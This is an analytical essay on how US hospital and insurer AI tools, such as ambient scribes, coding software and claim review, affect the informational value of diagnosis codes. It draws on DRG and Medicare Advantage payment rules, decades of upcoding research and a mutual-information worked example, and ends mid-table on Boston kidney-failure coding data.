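# How a shared record degrades when opposing AI systems both write and read it

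## What is the shared record, and what would it mean for it to lose information?

A shared record is a body of notes, codes and decisions that both sides of a transaction add to and rely on. The American medical record is the fullest example. A hospital writes down a patient's illnesses and treatment, and an insurer reads that account, decides what to pay, and adds its decision. An entry's writer is whoever makes it, and its readers are those who act on it. One organisation can be both a writer and a reader.

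People used to do nearly all of this writing and reading. Hospitals now use AI to draft notes and propose diagnosis codes, insurers use AI to check the resulting claims, and each side makes money when its software outperforms the other's. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a national body of insurers, estimated the cost of providers' AI billing tools at about $942 million over two years. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the toolmakers, in response, blame the billing system and say their products can correct years of under-documentation.

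That dispute is about money. A separate question is whether a reader can still learn from the record what was wrong with the patient. This affects people with no stake in the bill, such as the patient's next doctor. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists private information and mutual adaptation among the conditions that can make groups of AI systems fail, and a contested medical record has both.

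### One hospital stay, from conversation to appeal

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman, arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough and spends five days in the hospital with pneumonia. She has a Medicare Advantage plan. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65, and under Medicare Advantage the government pays a private insurer to cover them. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible people had such a plan, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

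Her record begins as a conversation. The hospital's software writes first: an ambient scribe, an AI that listens to the visit, drafts a note, which the doctor should then check. This saves the doctor time and gives the hospital a fuller note, which can support a larger bill. Some scribes may not store the recording or the transcript, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the federal government's audit office. Without them, the best evidence of what the patient said is lost, and the note takes its place. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, call this step the "first mile" of documentation, where a visit becomes data. They point out that scribes inherit the templates and billing logic of the hospital's existing system, and that disease registries, quality dashboards and prediction models all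 draw on the result.

After discharge, the hospital's coders read its notes and translate them into diagnosis codes, usually with software that suggests codes. The codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. GAO notes that newer tools may assign the codes without a human coder. The codes set the payment for the stay, so the hospital has a direct financial incentive at this step.

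Federal law requires coders to follow CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which has one set of rules for the principal diagnosis, the condition found to be chiefly responsible for the admission, and another for additional diagnoses. The 2025 edition describes accurate coding as a "joint effort" of provider and coder. Open Exam Prep's *Inpatient Guidelines and UHDDS Concepts* (2026), a study guide for coders, explains that a hospital codes an inpatient's uncertain diagnosis at discharge as if the doctor had confirmed it, while an outpatient clinic may never do so. If the doctor's final note for an inpatient lists "probable sepsis", a dangerous reaction to infection, the hospital codes sepsis, so the code can follow every rule and still be false. Insurers apply their own criteria, and ICD10monitor's *When the Coding Guidelines Meet the Two Controlling Systems*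 lists uncertain diagnoses first among the places where those criteria differ from the binding coding rules.

The hospital's billing software then sends a claim with the codes, the dates and the charges. The doctors bill separately for their own work. Most of the notes stay at the hospital unless the insurer asks for them.

Insurers use software to read claims, and the software may start reading before a claim is filed. Insurers can require approval before a planned treatment (prior authorization), check during a stay whether the patient still needs the bed (concurrent review), and judge the claim afterwards. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in which 37 percent of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding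 claims. The survey covered 93 insurers, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. It is two years old, so present use is probably higher.

The insurer now writes to the record too. It may pay the claim, refuse it, or downcode it, which here would mean paying for pneumonia alone on the grounds that the notes do not support sepsis. Each refusal that stands saves the insurer the cost of an expensive service. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that this saving drives insurers to automate cost control and providers to automate countermeasures.

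If the hospital objects, its software reads the refusal, estimates the odds of winning, and drafts an appeal from the notes. Hospitals and patients appeal only a small fraction of refusals, but Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans in which nearly 82 percent of appeals over prior authorization succeeded at least in part. That rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people tend to appeal the cases they expect to win. Mello and colleagues also warn that software trained on an insurer's past decisions may treat the insurer's old refusals as reliable evidence of which care was inappropriate.

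### Three ways an entry turns into money

Medicare pays hospitals for inpatient stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of stay with a set payment. Software assigns the group from the principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses, the procedures and a few facts about the patient. The payment is a base rate multiplied by the group's weight, with adjustments for local wages and certain kinds of hospital, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) puts the base rate for fiscal year 2026 at $7,277, made up of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital. Medicare splits most of the 346 basic groups into two or three according to whether the claim lists a complication or accompanying illness, and whether that illness counts as major, which makes 772 groups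 in all.

Suppose pneumonia alone has a weight of 0.8 and pneumonia with a major complication has a weight of 1.3 (both weights are invented). Before adjustments, the hospital receives $5,822 for the first stay and $9,460 for the second, so the one line on the claim that lists the complication is worth $3,638. A second major complication usually adds nothing to the payment because the stay is already in the top group, but it can keep the stay there if the insurer strikes out the first. Private plans commonly use the same groups in their contracts with hospitals.

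Doctors' own bills, by contrast, carry procedure codes, and the codes for visits come in levels, such as the three for a first hospital visit. The level, and therefore the payment, depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the work took, as described in the note. The diagnosis matters only as part of that description. This gives doctors little reason to list every illness in traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers itself, and MedPAC accepts that diagnoses there may be under-reported as a result. The record may therefore have had gaps before anyone tried to fill them for profit.

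Medicare uses the remaining method to pay insurers. It multiplies a Medicare Advantage plan's monthly base payment by each member's risk score (MedPAC, *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System*, 2025). The score is an index of the member's predicted medical spending, with 1.0 as the national average, and is based on demographic facts and diagnoses (MedPAC, 2026). Diagnoses from one year raise the payment for the next.

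In MedPAC's example under the 2022 rules, the plan would have received $8,010 for the year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes and no Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes). Of that, $6,726 was for his age and sex and $1,284 was for the diabetes. If his record had also shown vascular disease, the plan would have received another $3,620, for a total of $11,630, even though his actual health was the same.

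A higher risk score also increases the insurer's rebate, which is a share of the gap between the plan's bid and a benchmark that rises with the score. Plans spend rebates on extra benefits, which attract members. MedPAC gives an example of three plans with identical members who cost $900 a month each. Plan A, with a risk score of 0.97, gets a rebate of $15 a month. Plan B records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and its rebate to $52. Plan Z has a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating, and its rebate is $49, so heavier coding earns slightly more in this example than the top quality rating does.

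The insurer of the 74-year-old woman has two opposite interests in her diagnoses. It pays the hospital less if her stay looks simple, but as a Medicare Advantage plan it receives more from the government if she looks ill. The plan can also add diagnoses itself, which the government then reads to set payment. It finds them through chart reviews, which search existing records for diagnoses missing from the claims, and health risk assessments, which are often visits to the member's home. The insurer or its contractor often does this work without the patient's own doctor. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage*, from the inspector general of the federal health department, identifies both practices as open to misuse. CBS News, reporting on the inspector general's findings, reports that diagnoses appearing only on assessments and the chart reviews linked to them brought plans about $7.5 billion in one year,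 and that an average home assessment brought in about $1,869.

None of this proves that the additional diagnoses are false. MedPAC calls the tendency to record more diagnoses for similar patients "coding intensity" and lists both more complete documentation and fraud among its causes. These two causes often cannot be distinguished with the available data. The size of the effect is also disputed. MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare, while Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a CMS analysis that puts the figure at 1.5 to 2 percent.

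### How much of the record both sides see

One could fairly object that the two sides have no shared record to degrade. In MedCity News' *Prior Authorization is a Fight and AI Won't End It*, Mika Newton describes prior authorization as an argument between parties who "do not share a record". The insurer has claims data and its own policies, and the provider has notes, laboratory results, images and the patient. Newton runs a company that sells software for assembling medical records, which is a reason for some caution, but the description is accurate, if incomplete.

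Both sides hold private material. The hospital has most of the notes and, if it still exists, the recording of the visit. The insurer has claims from the patient's other providers and the output of its own software. According to Mello and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI.

The hospital and the insurer share the material that decides payment. Both have the claim with its codes, the authorization request and its attachments from the hospital, the insurer's decision with its stated reasons, and the file of any appeal. Both also see any chart the insurer requests for an audit or chart review. More of this material should move into electronic form under a federal rule on data exchange and prior authorization, which Healthcare Economist (2026) lists as binding Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and children's insurance programs. The government,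 which reads the risk scores, sees less than either party. It depends on what plans submit, and MedPAC finds the plans' data on their members' care incomplete.

"Shared record" therefore refers to the overlap, and the objection is correct that the overlap is much smaller than the full medical chart. But the codes matter more because the overlap is so small. An insurer that could examine the patient would learn little from a code for sepsis, but one that has only the claim has to infer the patient's condition from the code. If the code becomes a less reliable guide, the insurer can only ask for more documentation.

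### Measuring what a reader learns from a code

Researchers usually judge a diagnosis code by comparing it with a better source of truth. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza*, for example, compares hospital codes with laboratory tests for the virus. Two of its measures matter most here:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients who have the condition whose records carry the code.
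- Positive predictive value is the share of records carrying the code whose patients have the condition.

Each measure has a counterpart for patients without the condition. Specificity is the share of these patients whose records lack the code, and negative predictive value is the share of records without the code that belong to these patients.

These numbers can differ widely. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* reports that, across the hospitals it covers, the codes for severe sepsis had a median predictive value of 78.7 percent but a median sensitivity of 25.6 percent. A recorded code was usually right, but a reader could conclude little from a missing one, because the typical hospital left about three quarters of its cases uncoded. Sensitivity ranged from 10.7 percent at one hospital to 58.5 percent at another, so how much a reader could infer from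 a missing code depended on the hospital.

Since the two measures can move in opposite directions, an answer about the record's informational value needs a single quantity that takes in both. Information theory supplies one, mutual information, which is the average amount by which seeing an entry reduces the reader's uncertainty. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a condition has probability p, the uncertainty about it is

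H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at one bit when p is one half. Write D for whether the patient has the condition and C for whether the code is present. The mutual information is then

I(C; D) = H(D) − H(D | C)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains after the reader has looked, averaged over records with the code and records without it. A code that appears at random scores zero. A code that is always right, present or absent, scores the full H(D).

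All of these measures depend on knowing who was really ill, and that information is often unreliable. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a 2026 systematic review, rates 44.6 percent of its studies at high risk of bias in how they determined who was ill. It also finds that sensitivity and predictive value vary considerably between studies, and more than the two measures for healthy patients do.

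### A thousand stays

An invented hospital has 1,000 stays, and in 100 of them the patient has a condition that raises payment. Before looking at any code, a reader knows only that each patient has a one in ten chance of having the condition, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per stay. Over time, the hospital codes in three different ways.

| | At first | Fuller coding | Looser coding |
|---|---|---|---|
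| True cases coded | 60 | 95 | 95 |
| False cases coded | 20 | 105 | 405 |
| True cases missed | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 88.3% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 47.5% | 19% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.7% | 99.4% | 99% |
| Mutual information per stay | 0.17 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.08 bits |

The code becomes much less reliable between the first column and the second. At first, a reader who sees it can be fairly confident that the case is real, but later it is right only about half the time. Yet the record as a whole becomes more informative, because far fewer of the stays without the code are real cases. The number falls from 40 out of 920 to 5 out of 800.

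At first, each of the 80 coded stays leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and each of the 920 uncoded stays leaves 0.26. Averaged over all 1,000 stays, that is 0.06 plus 0.24, or 0.30 bits, down from the original 0.47, so the reader gains 0.17 bits. Under fuller coding, each of the 200 coded stays leaves almost a full bit, but each of the 800 uncoded stays leaves only 0.05. The average is then 0.20 plus 0.04, or 0.24 bits, and the reader gains 0.23.

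Looser coding finds no more true cases and adds 300 false ones, so half of all stays now carry the code. Seeing it raises the reader's estimate only from 10 percent to 19 percent, and the information gain falls to 0.08 bits, about half of what it was at the start. With 95 true cases coded, the record remains more informative than it was originally until the false codes pass about 185, when the predictive value has fallen to roughly 34 percent.

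This example separates four changes that are easily confused. The number of codes rises from 80 to 200 to 500. Payments rise too. If each code adds $3,000, the extra bill goes from $240,000 to $600,000 to $1.5 million. False codes also increase, from 20 to 105 to 405. Only the information in the record rises and then falls. Anyone judging the record by the bill or the number of false codes would think it got steadily worse, when it actually became more informative at the first step.

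The other three do not always occur together either. A spare major complication adds an entry but no payment. Payment can rise with no additional entry when a writer replaces one code with a more severe one. Medicare Advantage plans recorded complicated diabetes far more often than traditional Medicare did, and plain diabetes less often. MedPAC recounts that CMS gave all the diabetes categories the same value in the risk score because of that difference. False entries can also increase without upcoding (recording a higher-paying code than the facts support), since the inpatient rule on "probable" diagnoses is enough to produce some.

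Caution can also make the record lose information. Suppose refusals make the hospital so wary that it codes only the 10 most certain of its 100 cases, and none falsely. The predictive value is 100 percent and the bill is tiny. But the record now yields only 0.03 bits per stay, less than under the loosest coding in the table, because it doesn't distinguish the other 90 cases from patients without the condition.

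Mutual information has three limits as a measure. It weighs missed cases and false ones only by their effect on uncertainty, though their consequences for a patient or an insurer can be very different. It also depends on what else the reader can see, so a code adds nothing for someone who already has the laboratory result. And it measures what a reader could learn if they knew the current error rates. An insurer that still assumes 75 percent of coded stays are true cases after the move to fuller coding will expect 150 among the 200 coded stays, when there are 95, and so may make worse decisions even though the record is more informative.

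Learning the new rates takes more than an ordinary audit. An insurer that pulls charts only for claims carrying the code can measure predictive value, which falls from 75 percent to 47.5 and then to 19. It cannot see the number of missed cases fall from 40 to 5, because those patients were never in its sample. To learn that the second column is an improvement on the first, someone has to check the stays without the code as well.

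## How did payment by diagnosis change what was recorded before AI?

In 1981, two years before Medicare began paying hospitals by diagnosis-related group, the physician Donald Simborg warned of "DRG creep" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He expected hospitals to record more complexity, whether or not their patients changed, because the new system would in effect pay them for doing so.

In 1984, the first year of payment by diagnosis, Medicare paid more per discharge than it had projected because cases had shifted toward the better-paid diagnosis-related groups (DRGs). The case-mix index measures this shift as the average DRG weight of the patients treated. When the index rises by 3 percent, Medicare pays about 3 percent more per stay. In *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase*, Carter and Ginsburg (1985) tried to divide the rise among three possible causes: changes in how doctors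 practiced, patients needing more care, and changes in what hospitals wrote down. In 1986 they estimated that coding had pushed the index up by 2.8 percent through fiscal 1984.

Later researchers have had to make much the same distinction between sicker patients and more aggressive coding. This is hard to do from bills alone, because either one can lead a hospital to send Medicare the same claims.

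### Coding the same charts twice

In 1988, Hsia, Krushat and Fagan recoded patient charts and found that 21 percent of the records had the wrong diagnosis-related group. Of these errors, 61.7 percent favored the hospital, more than chance would explain. Together, the errors raised the average hospital's case-mix index by 1.9 percent. This pattern could arise without deceit if billing offices double-checked only the claims that looked too low.

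To measure how much of the rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 1986 and 1987 was creep, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) had coders recode a nationally representative sample of 7,887 Medicare charts from the two years. If coders apply one standard to both years, the index based on their codes changes only when the charts describe different patients, and any further rise in the hospitals' own index comes from coding. About two-thirds of the rise reflected a real change in patients. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding in general, and some came from changes to the program that assigns the groups. Carter and colleagues concluded that most of the additional $1 billion Medicare had paid appeared justified.

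The index rose by about 3.3 percent between 1987 and 1988, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, attributed only half of the rise to patients' real needs.

These splits assume that the chart is accurate. If a doctor starts writing "acute respiratory failure" for patients who are merely short of breath, the second coder reads the same words as the first and counts the change as real. This problem matters more with AI scribes than it did with coders in the 1980s, because a scribe drafts the text that an auditor would use to check the code.

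Although coding had become heavier, an inspection by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that DRG coding had also become more accurate. The payment agency, which reviewed a draft of the inspection in May 1992, attributed the improvement to hospitals' growing experience, outside review of their claims, and its own efforts to educate them.

### When the price of a complication changed

Medicare changed its payment rules in the same year in which Carter and colleagues found more creep, and the economist Leemore Dafny saw that the change amounted to an experiment. In 1987, 190 of the 473 payment groups came in pairs that covered the same diagnosis. The better-paid group in each pair took patients who were over 69 or had complications, and the other took everyone else. After its analysts found that age by itself made little difference to cost, Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated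 the weights in 1988 (Dafny and Dranove, 2006, *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*). Payments rose by an average of 11.3 percent for the better-paid groups and fell by 6.2 percent for the others. Recording a complication became worth about $550 more per admission than before.

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) examines a change in Medicare's payment formula, using a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. The affected diagnoses made up 43 percent of Medicare admissions. They were grouped in pairs, each with a higher-paying top group and a lower-paying bottom group. The payment gap widened much more in some pairs than in others, so Dafny could compare pairs within the same hospitals. Hospitals moved the most patients into top groups where the gap had widened the most, although the formula change had not made patients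 sicker. For-profit hospitals did this more than others. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011) puts the gain to hospitals at $330 million to $425 million a year.

Dafny found that care mostly hadn't changed along with the codes. There was little change in admissions for the affected diagnoses, or in total costs, length of stay, surgeries, days in intensive care or deaths in the hospital. Hospitals spent the extra money on patients across all diagnoses, not just the affected ones.

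This is strong evidence of recoding and weaker evidence of false codes. Economists in this literature use "upcoding" broadly, and Dafny and Dranove apply it to everything from careful documentation of every accompanying illness to outright manipulation of the record. The 1988 change also gave hospitals a legitimate reason to record more. Until then, a 75-year-old's stay qualified for the top payment group on age alone, so a hospital gained nothing by listing her complications. Some of the complications that appeared in records after 1988 had presumably been present but unlisted before. Unchanged care is as consistent with this fuller recording as with invented complications.

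Dafny and Dranove also studied what happened to hospitals that were slow to respond. They defined a hospital's "room to upcode" as how much its average DRG weight would rise if it moved every patient in a bottom group to the matching top group. This is roughly the percentage of Medicare revenue the hospital was forgoing. The median hospital's room to upcode rose from 1.3 in 1987 to 6.3 in 1988, then fell to 5.7 in 1989. In for-profit chains it fell faster, from 6.0 to 4.8.

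Between 1989 and 1992, independent hospitals with unusually large room to code more heavily were more likely to hand their management to a for-profit chain. A one-standard-deviation increase in room raised the probability by half a percentage point, on a base of 3.3 percent. Room did not predict these handovers before the rule change or after 1992, and it never predicted joining a nonprofit chain. The hospitals that changed management then increased their top coding more than similar hospitals that stayed independent. Heavier coding could therefore spread even if no individual manager changed habits, because some hospitals that coded lightly got new managers.

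Pneumonia also gave hospitals room to choose a better-paid diagnosis, because it is often hard to tell apart from other respiratory infections, and the respiratory-infection group paid about $2,000 more. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, followed the share of these stays that hospitals put in the most expensive group between 1989 and 1996. It rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that were nonprofit throughout, by 23 points at those that were for-profit throughout, and by 37 points at those that had converted to for-profit status. The 27-point difference between converted hospitals and those that stayed nonprofit is hard to explain by the somewhat sicker patients that new owners might attract. Nonprofits in markets with many for-profit competitors used the most expensive group almost as often as those competitors did.

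After 1996 the share dropped significantly, following lawsuits and bad publicity, which would not have ended a real epidemic of severe infections. Dafny and Dranove also count at least six vendors that had built software by 1996 to help private insurers detect upcoding.

### The rise of the most severe stay

Today's severity levels date from 2007, when Medicare redrew its payment groups. *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* (2018) describes the change as a significant restructuring. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021) gives the prices of the three pneumonia groups as $4,175 without complications, $5,691 with a minor complication and $8,505 with a major one. The inspector general's staff counted all paid Medicare stays from fiscal 2014 through 2019.

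| Severity level billed | Change in number of stays | Average days, 2014 | Average days, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +19% | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | −12% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Low | −22% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Groups without severity levels | −10% | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| All stays | −5% | 5.1 | 4.9 |

By 2019, 40 percent of stays were billed at the high severity level, and these accounted for $54.6 billion of the $109.8 billion Medicare spent on all stays. The inspector general reasoned that sicker patients stay longer. But high-severity stays had become shorter, and the average length of all stays had barely changed (by 0.1 days before rounding), so a change in billing was the likelier explanation.

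Relabeling would produce this pattern. A stay of five and a half days is long for the medium level and short for the high one, so moving a patient with that stay from medium to high lowers both averages without anyone going home sooner. But the table could look the same if hospitals had learned to discharge everyone a little faster while their patients really were getting sicker. Each level's average would fall, and the shift toward longer-stay levels would keep the overall average nearly steady. Stays also got shorter in the groups without severity levels, which relabeling between levels can't explain.

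The report's other warning signs are also suggestive at best. Almost 30 percent of high-severity stays were more than 20 percent shorter than the mean for their group, and Medicare paid $4.9 billion more for them than it would have at the next level down. But a few very long stays can pull a mean well above the typical case. In 54 percent of high-severity stays, only one diagnosis qualified the stay for that level, even though the claims listed 18 secondary diagnoses on average, but the rules require only one major complication. The variation between hospitals is harder to dismiss. Most billed between 13 and 52 percent of their stays at the high level, while the top 5 percent billed up to 79 percent. The HHS Office of Inspector General wanted targeted reviews of such hospitals. It reported that CMS declined but acknowledged that someone still had to determine how much of the change was upcoding.

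In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) tried to separate changes in coding from changes in patients. Using nearly 38 million discharges from 553 hospitals in five states, covering all insurers, they estimated for each basic diagnosis group how a patient's age, sex, race, insurer, prior health, length of stay and hospital predicted a top-severity code in a base year. They then applied that formula to later patients. Between 2011 and 2019, top-severity discharges rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 people, or 41 percent. They estimated that under the base year's coding habits, the rate would have risen to 19.4, or 13 percent. The unexplained difference of 4.8 discharges per 1,000 people is a little over two-thirds of the increase, and they link it to $14.6 billion in payments in 2019 alone.

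The use of some codes rose quickly. Among heart failure stays, one code for a sudden worsening of a chronic condition rose from 2.7 percent of discharges in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019. Among pneumonia stays, acute respiratory failure with low oxygen rose from 9.0 to 16.7 percent. Adjusting for differences in hospitals' technology and quality did not meaningfully change the overall estimate, which weakens the faster-discharge explanation.

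Crespin and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, because patients may have become sicker in ways that discharge data miss. But the figure could also be too low, which makes the bound less firm. Their measure of prior health, an index of pre-existing conditions, comes from the same hospitals' records. It rose by 14 percent between 2011 and 2015 and by 19 percent between 2016 and 2019. If part of that growth came from fuller recording, the index overstated how much sicker patients had become, and the model predicted too many severe cases.

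### Finding extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Under risk scoring, an insurer gains from a fuller record. Comparing its members' scores with those of people in traditional Medicare can miss heavy coding, because people choose which to join. If healthier people pick private plans, their good health can offset the effect of heavy coding on the average score.

Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, in *Upcoding* (2020), got around this by looking at whole counties. Let m be the share of a county's Medicare population in private plans, s the average score that everyone there would have under traditional coding, and a the average that the plans' own members would have under it. If plans raise each member's score by a proportion c, the county's average score is

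R = s + m × a × c

People who move from traditional Medicare into a plan change groups but stay in the county. If plans coded no more heavily than traditional Medicare, c would be zero and R would not change, no matter how healthy the movers were. If R rises as plans gain members, coding is the likely reason.

In an invented county where s is 1.0, plan members would score 0.8 under traditional coding, but plans code 10 percent more heavily, so their members score 0.88. If a fifth of the population is in plans, the people left in traditional Medicare average 1.05, and a direct comparison would wrongly suggest that plans code less heavily. The extra coding becomes visible when membership grows from 20 to 40 percent and members' underlying average stays at 0.8, because the county's average score then rises from 1.016 to 1.032.

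Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans had scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. MedPAC summarizes the result as scores rising about 6 percent faster in the first year after joining and about 2 percent faster in the second. The method assumes that counties where plans grew did not also become sicker for unrelated reasons. A doctor who learns to list more diagnoses for plan members may also do so for other patients, which complicates the estimate.

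Studies with other designs also found that plan members' scores grew faster. One cited by MedPAC used prescription records to hold health constant and found a difference of about 1 percent a year from 2008 to 2015. Another followed people who stayed in their plans from 2008 to 2013 and found a difference of 1.2 percent.

Part of the gap comes from in-home health risk assessments and chart reviews, as Paul Jacobs concluded in a 2024 study, *In-Home Health Risk Assessments and Chart Reviews Contribute to Coding Intensity*. Traditional Medicare has little counterpart to these searches for diagnoses. Their contribution can be measured by removing every diagnosis that appears nowhere else and recalculating the payment. The inspector general's figure of $7.5 billion a year covers payments for such diagnoses. Plans have a clear incentive to search, since MedPAC calculates that one more diagnosis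 from the 20 most common payment categories brings a plan about $3,400 a year on average.

Such a diagnosis is harder to interpret, because no doctor or hospital billed for treating it that year. It may be false, a real illness that everyone neglected, or something like an old amputation that needed no attention, and the payment is the same in each case.

### MedPAC's estimate and its critics

MedPAC expects plan members' scores in 2026 to be 10 percent higher than those of similar people, down from about 14 percent in 2024. It attributes most of the drop to a revised risk formula. By law, CMS reduces all plans' scores to compensate. The 2026 reduction is 5.9 percent, which leaves scores about 4 percent too high, at a cost of $22 billion.

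Critics and reporters often confuse the $22 billion, the only part that concerns what plans record, with a larger number. MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare, but it attributes $57 billion of that to favorable selection, meaning that plans attract people who cost less than their scores predict. The USC Schaeffer Center, which defends MedPAC against an industry campaign, distinguishes the effect of selection from the effect of what plans record.

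MedPAC's estimate of coding assumes that plan members are as ill, on average, as other people who match them in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution. MedPAC attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. The estimate therefore counts some real illness as coding if plan members are sicker than their demographics suggest, and is too low if they are healthier.

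MedPAC cites recent studies with estimates slightly higher than its own. One estimated 10.1 percent for 2016 and 17.4 percent for 2021, but it used the same demographic method as MedPAC, so it shares the same assumption. A study that followed people who switched from traditional Medicare into plans is more persuasive, and it estimated 18.6 percent for 2021. A third study adjusted for differences in mortality and estimated 8.4 percent for 2014.

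A study that used laboratory results and medical records instead of diagnosis codes found that, after adjustment for age and sex, diabetes was more common among plan members than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. In the data that plans submit for payment, another study found obesity recorded 96 percent more often and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. A difference in members' health does not easily explain a gap that large.

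The gap between MedPAC's figure and the much lower CMS figure that Buck cites depends on whether the CMS figure is net of the 5.9 percent reduction. If it is, it should be compared with MedPAC's 4 percent, and the gap is much smaller. Becker's' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* also quotes a complaint that MedPAC ignores the program's "superior value". That may be a reason to pay plans more, but it is irrelevant to how many diagnoses they record.

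MedPAC has also revised its own estimates. In 2025 it projected that total payments that year would be 20 percent above traditional Medicare. A year later it put the figure at 17 percent, almost entirely because newer data had lowered its estimate of coding. It seems fair to conclude that plans do code more heavily, but that the average difference is uncertain by several points and plans vary widely. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose coding fell below CMS's adjustment, while eight companies had scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare levels.

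### Electronic records as an earlier shock

All of these incentives already existed when hospitals kept paper records. Electronic records took less effort to write, which makes them the closest precedent for AI.

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, by Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, examines the 2007 redrawing of the payment groups, which required hospitals to document more to bill for a top group. Hospitals that already had electronic records could presumably do this with less work, so the paper compares how they and other hospitals changed after the reform. Those with electronic records documented relatively more of the top codes. In an earlier version of the paper, Gowrisankaran and colleagues object to studies that attribute every such increase to the pursuit of revenue, because reporting complete information takes work. On their account, a hospital may leave a true complication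 off the bill because writing it up isn't worth the effort, and would include it if writing it up became easier.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found the opposite in their 2014 paper, *No Evidence Found That Hospitals Are Using New Electronic Health Records to Increase Medicare Reimbursements*. They compared hospitals that had recently adopted electronic records with similar hospitals that had not. Payments to both groups grew at about the same pace.

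These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gowrisankaran and colleagues measured the use of top codes just after a reform made those codes harder to justify, when easier documentation should help most. Adler-Milstein and Jha measured what happened after hospitals installed a system, without such a rule change. A new system may also take years to affect billing, and hospitals without full electronic records could still use coding software. Neither study was randomized, so hospitals that adopted early may differ from others in management and ambition as well as equipment.

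The precedent for AI is therefore mixed. Making records easier to write seems to increase coding when the payer has just asked for more detail, but may have little effect on payment otherwise. With the electronic records of that period, however, a person still had to think of the diagnosis. Software that proposes the diagnosis removes that work.

### More payment from fewer errors

Nearly all of this research counts codes or dollars, which can rise whether or not the record becomes more informative. For example, Hsia and colleagues found that 21 of every 100 records carried the wrong group. About 13 of those errors favored the hospital; suppose the other 8 cost it money. If the hospital corrects only those 8, its case-mix index rises, Medicare pays more, and the number of wrong records falls to 13. If it instead leaves them and adds 8 new errors in its own favor, the index rises by a similar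 amount, but 29 records are wrong.

An economist with Dafny's data would see more top codes and unchanged care in both cases. MedPAC's method would also yield higher coding intensity in both if the same two kinds of change occurred in risk scores. Recoding the charts would distinguish the hospitals, but Carter and colleagues wanted to measure the net change in the index, where an upward error in one record cancels a downward error in another, even though both records mislead a reader.

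Even the laboratory comparison can't show whether individual records are correct, because it measures only how common an illness is in a population. The number of diabetes codes could match the number of diabetics even if many of the codes were in the wrong people's records.

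## Did the codes tell readers less as coding intensified?

To find out whether codes became less informative, researchers have to compare them, patient by patient if possible, with something that payment doesn't directly affect, such as a laboratory result, the use of a ventilator, or a death. These measures are imperfect because doctors decide which tests to order, but coders can't change a patient's blood chemistry.

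### Kidney failure at two Boston hospitals

The most direct evidence comes from two large academic hospitals in Boston. In *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) examined 191,695 stays between 2005 and 2013 in which a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign of suspected infection. For each type of organ failure, they compared the discharge codes with a clinical marker whose definition stayed the same for all nine years. The marker for acute kidney failure was creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, at a blood level of at least 2.0 mg/dL and at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline.

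| | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays that met the creatinine marker | 3,144 | 2,338 |
| Stays with the kidney failure code | 2,857 | 4,924 |
| Sensitivity | 59.3% | 87.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 65.2% | 41.5% |
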